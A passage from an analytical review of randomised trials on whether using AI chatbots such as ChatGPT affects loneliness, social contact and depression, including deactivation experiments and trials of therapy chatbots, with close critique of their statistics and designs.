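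Participants also know which group they are in, as in the social media experiments, so their expectations can affect their answers. A trial's result applies to the kind of people who agree to take part, and to the few weeks the trial lasts.

### Two weeks without AI assistants

Zhao and colleagues ran their deactivation experiment from Stanford between May and July 2026, with 625 American ChatGPT users from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. To qualify, people had to use ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and be willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The researchers randomly assigned 306 participants to stop using AI for 14 days and 319 to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

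The table shows how much more the two-week group changed than the one-day group, in standard deviations. The figures cover the two weeks of the experiment, except in the last two rows.

| Outcome | Two-week group compared with one-day group | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.10 lower | 0.028 |
| Social support | 0.10 higher | 0.015 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | 0.18 higher | 0.019 |
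| Satisfaction with social contact | 0.14 higher | 0.053 |
| Social interactions, from daily reports | 0.15 higher | 0.007 |
| Time spent socialising, from daily reports | 0.13 higher | 0.077 |
| Time spent working, from daily reports | 0.05 lower | 0.576 |
| Loneliness two weeks after the experiment | 0.16 lower | 0.016 |
| Emotional state two weeks after the experiment | 0.08 better | 0.294 |

The average increase in the time people spent socialising after giving up AI was not significant, although the abstract reports a significant increase. The gap between the groups did widen significantly from day to day. The evidence that giving up AI led to more frequent contact is firmer.

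Zhao and colleagues also measured emotional state and general well-being, but used no depression questionnaire. They found no significant effect on either measure during the two-week break or afterwards. They had planned the sample to detect effects of 0.3 standard deviations, almost twice the gap in depressive symptoms in the January survey. Repeated questioning made the experiment more precise than planned, at least for loneliness, where the margin of error was about 0.09. If they measured emotional state as precisely, they should have detected an improvement the size of the January gap during the break. The later result is less informative. Its interval, roughly converted into PHQ-9 points, runs from 0.4 points worse to 1.5 points better, and participants could use AI again by then.

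The result for loneliness is believable but not solid. Zhao and colleagues had registered separate predictions about loneliness and emotional state, and only the one about loneliness was confirmed. A simple correction for testing two predictions would raise its p-value from 0.028 to 0.056. The two-week group could also earn an $80 bonus for complying, against $5.71 for the one-day group, and the money may have pleased people. More people dropped out of the one-day group (26%) than the two-week group (14%), although reweighting the data to allow for this gave similar estimates. Among people in the two-week group who completed the final survey of the two-week period, 81% had never broken the rules, so noncompliance can't have hidden much of an effect.

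The larger effect at the follow-up doesn't show that the benefit grew, because only 442 people answered and the researchers used a different statistical model. The two-week group reported still using AI less than the one-day group, so part of the lasting effect may come from continued moderation. However, usage records from the 326 people who shared them showed no significant difference between the groups.

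In their written comments, 42% of the two-week group reported little or no change in their social lives, and about as many described an improvement. Some had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues instead of asking an AI. Only 7.7% of the comments mentioned turning to people like this, so most of the change probably had other causes, such as more free time.

The participants used AI mostly for practical tasks rather than for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of them, and only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared were relationships or personal reflection. If using AI for practical tasks makes people lonelier, and loneliness makes people depressed, we would expect work use to be linked with depressive symptoms, but the January survey found no significant link.

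Both results can still be right. "Productivity" is broader than work, and someone who asks ChatGPT which vacuum cleaner to buy would have ticked "personal use" in the January survey. The expected link is also tiny. A fall of 0.10 standard deviations corresponds to about 0.7 points on the PHQ-9, and if half of it carried over from loneliness to depression, the survey would have had to detect a difference of 0.3 points. By a rough calculation, that is about its margin of error for work use. The experiment also found no significant effect on mood, its closest outcome to depression, so the two studies agree there.

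Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 ChatGPT users and excluded anyone who wanted more than $40 to go without AI for a week. A person who relies on a chatbot to get through the evenings might well want more, so the experiment provides the least evidence about the people clinicians worry about most.

### The MIT and OpenAI trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to talk about personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. A personal conversation might be about what the person was grateful for, and an impersonal one about how historical events shaped technology.

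The trial did not measure depression. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) lists its registered questions, which concern loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The trial also had no group that went without AI. Loneliness and socialising both fell very slightly over the four weeks, but Fang and colleagues note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

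In the revised version of the paper, the assigned conditions had no significant effect on loneliness or socialising. The first version, from March 2025, had reported small differences, such as less loneliness with voice than with text, and more after personal conversations than after open-ended ones. Those estimates adjusted for how long people talked each day, but the assignment itself had affected this. Daily use was 4.4 minutes with text and 6.2 with the expressive voice. Adjusting for it partly undoes the random assignment, because it compares unusually talkative text users with ordinary voice users.

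The trial's best-known result is that people who used ChatGPT more ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after accounting for their starting levels. This result is observational, despite coming from a randomised trial, because participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, with individual averages ranging from 1 to 28 minutes a day. It is also weaker evidence than surveys that measure AI use in one wave and mood in the next, because here use and outcome developed over the same four weeks.

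In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk and colleagues (2025) adjusted an AI model's internal activity to vary how strongly it sought a relationship with its user. Zhao and colleagues cite this as one of two studies over similar periods that found limited evidence of any change in psychological well-being.

### Relief after a chat and loneliness after a month

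Short experiments have found much more favorable results for chatbots. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues had people talk to bots that had been given different instructions. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a single 15-minute conversation with a useless bot had no effect on loneliness, while a helpful but unempathetic bot reduced it a little and a friendly, empathetic one reduced it about as much as talking to a person did. In another study, people who talked to the friendly bot every day for a week also reported feeling less lonely.

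Li, Folk and colleagues tested whether texting makes people less lonely in general, rather than just after a pleasant chat. Students texted a supportive chatbot, texted another student, or kept a journal for two weeks. According to UBC News' *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), the chatbot eased negative mood, but only the students who texted another student were less lonely at the end. The bot expressed more empathy than the human partners. Li suggests that people also need the chance to give support, which a chatbot doesn't offer.

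In the largest experiment, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days, while a control group carried on as usual. In the AI group, loneliness and depressive feelings rose, life satisfaction fell, and people ate more dinners alone. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*, reports that the experiment had 12,365 participants and that the AI group also spent less time with friends and family. On average, they still found the conversations pleasant.

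Fréget and colleagues' analysis plan, *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026), sets out two opposite predictions. Daily conversations might help people put their worries into words and get useful responses, or they might encourage rumination (going over the same troubles again and again). The researchers fixed their outcomes and their correction for multiple tests in advance, so it is hard to dismiss the result as the product of a search for evidence of harm.

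Participants rated how depressed they had felt *yesterday*, from 0 to 10. This measure is much narrower than depression as the January survey defined it, and a rise in the rating could reflect only a bad day.

The abstract describes the effects as consistent but doesn't give their sizes, and with so many participants even a very small effect can be statistically significant. The trial was designed to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.06 standard deviations if 8,000 people finished, as expected. On the PHQ-9, that effect would be about 0.4 points, less than half the January gap.

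The comparison also can't separate the effect of using AI from the effect of thinking daily about one's feelings, goals and concerns, which the chatbot group did for a month and the control group was not instructed to do. Writing about one's worries in a notebook for a month might have had a similar effect. The study by Li, Folk and colleagues made a fairer comparison by including a journal group, but it had far too few participants to detect effects as small as the French trial could.

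How closely participants followed their instructions is also uncertain, because the researchers never saw the conversations and relied on participants to count the days on which they had one. According to the registry entry, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026), the control group could go on using AI and counted their personal conversations too. People who skipped the task, and people in the control group who confided in a chatbot anyway, made the groups more alike, which would normally make the harm look smaller than it is.

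In the French trial, people who talked to AI more ate alone more often, and in the Stanford trial, people who stopped using it saw others more often. Because both experiments assigned AI use at random, they are the best evidence so far that it displaces human contact. The evidence about mood is less consistent, since mood worsened in the French trial but did not detectably improve in the Stanford one. Perhaps personal conversations with AI affect mood while practical use doesn't, or perhaps an effect as small as the French one can't be detected in a study of 625 people.

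### Chatbots as treatment

Trials of chatbots meant to treat depression have mostly found that they reduce symptoms. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at risk of an eating disorder. After four weeks, depressive symptoms had fallen further among its users than among people on a waiting list. This is evidence that a carefully designed chatbot can help people with symptoms, but we can infer little from it about ChatGPT. Comparison with a waiting list also makes treatments look more effective, because people on the list know they are not yet being treated.

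Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, tested ChatGPT and used the PHQ-9, so their trial most closely matches what the January survey measured. They assigned 147 English-speaking adults to one of three groups for three weeks. One group had nine sessions with ChatMind, an AI therapy app. Another had nine conversations with ChatGPT, in which they were to talk about whatever was bothering them as if to a therapist. The third only filled in the questionnaires. The participants weren't patients, and anyone in psychiatric treatment was ineligible.

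Average depression scores fell by about 2.0 points with ChatMind and 1.8 points with ChatGPT, while the control group's average rose by about 0.6 points. Relative to the control group, the improvements were 2.7 and 2.5 points. Kuta and colleagues note that both are below the roughly 3.3 points that count as a meaningful improvement. That threshold is better suited to judging one patient's progress than to judging a group average, which could combine large improvements in some people with none in others.

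The interval for the improvement is 0.6 to 4.7 points with ChatMind and 0.3 to 4.6 points with ChatGPT. The paper's table omits the minus sign at one end of each interval, so both appear to include zero. In the January survey, daily users had more depressive symptoms than never-users. At face value, ChatGPT reduced symptoms by more than twice that difference.

There are several reasons not to take it at face value:

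- The comparison between ChatGPT and the control group was exploratory, with no correction for multiple tests.
- A second depression questionnaire showed no significant improvement in either chatbot group.
- The researchers recruited partly through a well-being app from the company that owns ChatMind, and most participants liked the idea of AI therapy from the start. The control group knew that they would have to wait three weeks for the app.
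- Many people dropped out. The text gives follow-up rates that add up to 63% of participants, but a table counts only 48% as not having dropped out. People with a more favourable attitude to AI were more likely to complete the follow-up survey.
- With groups this small, the lottery didn't balance them well. Women made up 86% of the control group and 64% of the ChatMind group, and education levels differed significantly too, so the researchers had to adjust for such traits.

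Reviews that pool many trials found similar average improvements in depression. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined ten studies with 1,301 participants and found an improvement of 0.40 standard deviations, but practically no effect on anxiety across eight studies. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* found an improvement of 0.46 across 11 trials with 2,220 participants. Its confidence interval runs from 1.02 better to 0.10 worse, which is inconsistent with the reported p-value of 0.01. Results also varied so much between trials that the predicted effect in a new setting ranges from a very large benefit to a moderate harm.

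These averages include older chatbots that choose from prepared answers. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress*, a review of trials in adolescents and young adults, found significant benefits for chatbots that retrieve or follow scripted responses, but its estimate for generative chatbots was too imprecise to be significant. The averages are therefore a poor guide to the effects of ChatGPT, which is generative.

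### What the trials say about harm

The French trial and the one by Kuta and colleagues both assigned people to discuss personal matters with a general-purpose chatbot, but mood worsened in one and improved in the other. The French trial deserves far more weight because it had more than 80 times as many participants, a registered plan for its main comparison, and a sample from a general survey panel rather than from users of a well-being app. The trials also differed in how much use they assigned. Nine conversations in three weeks about whatever is bothering a person may do less harm than 28 in four weeks, which continue on days when nothing is wrong.

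There is now experimental evidence that one kind of AI use can make people feel somewhat worse, which neither the January survey nor the emulated trial could provide. It is much less clear that this effect explains the January gap. If daily personal conversations raised depressive symptoms by 0.1 standard deviations, or 0.7 points on the PHQ-9, and a fifth of daily users had them, average scores among all daily users would rise by 0.13 points, about an eighth of the gap. The 0.1 is a guess, and a fifth is a high estimate, since only about one in five chatbot users in Pew's 2026 survey had *ever* sought emotional support from one.

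The Stanford experiment comes closer to testing the January link, because it withdrew all AI use from regular users. It found no significant change in mood, which is some evidence against a harm of a full point, at least if a two-week break would undo it. But two weeks is a short time for depression to lift. If someone had gradually lost friends because of AI use, seeing a few more people in May wouldn't restore those friendships. No trial has yet randomised ordinary, mixed AI use for several months and measured depression with the PHQ-9.

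None of these trials can show whether depression makes people use AI more. Random assignment makes the comparison fair because mood doesn't affect who uses a chatbot, but it also prevents researchers from observing whether depressed people choose to use AI more. The trials could have produced the same results even if low mood were the main reason people in the January survey used AI daily.

Participants in the MIT and OpenAI trial chose how long they talked to the chatbot, so some of the heavier users may have talked more because they were lonely. To test this, researchers would have to change the mood of randomly chosen people and then record how much they used AI.
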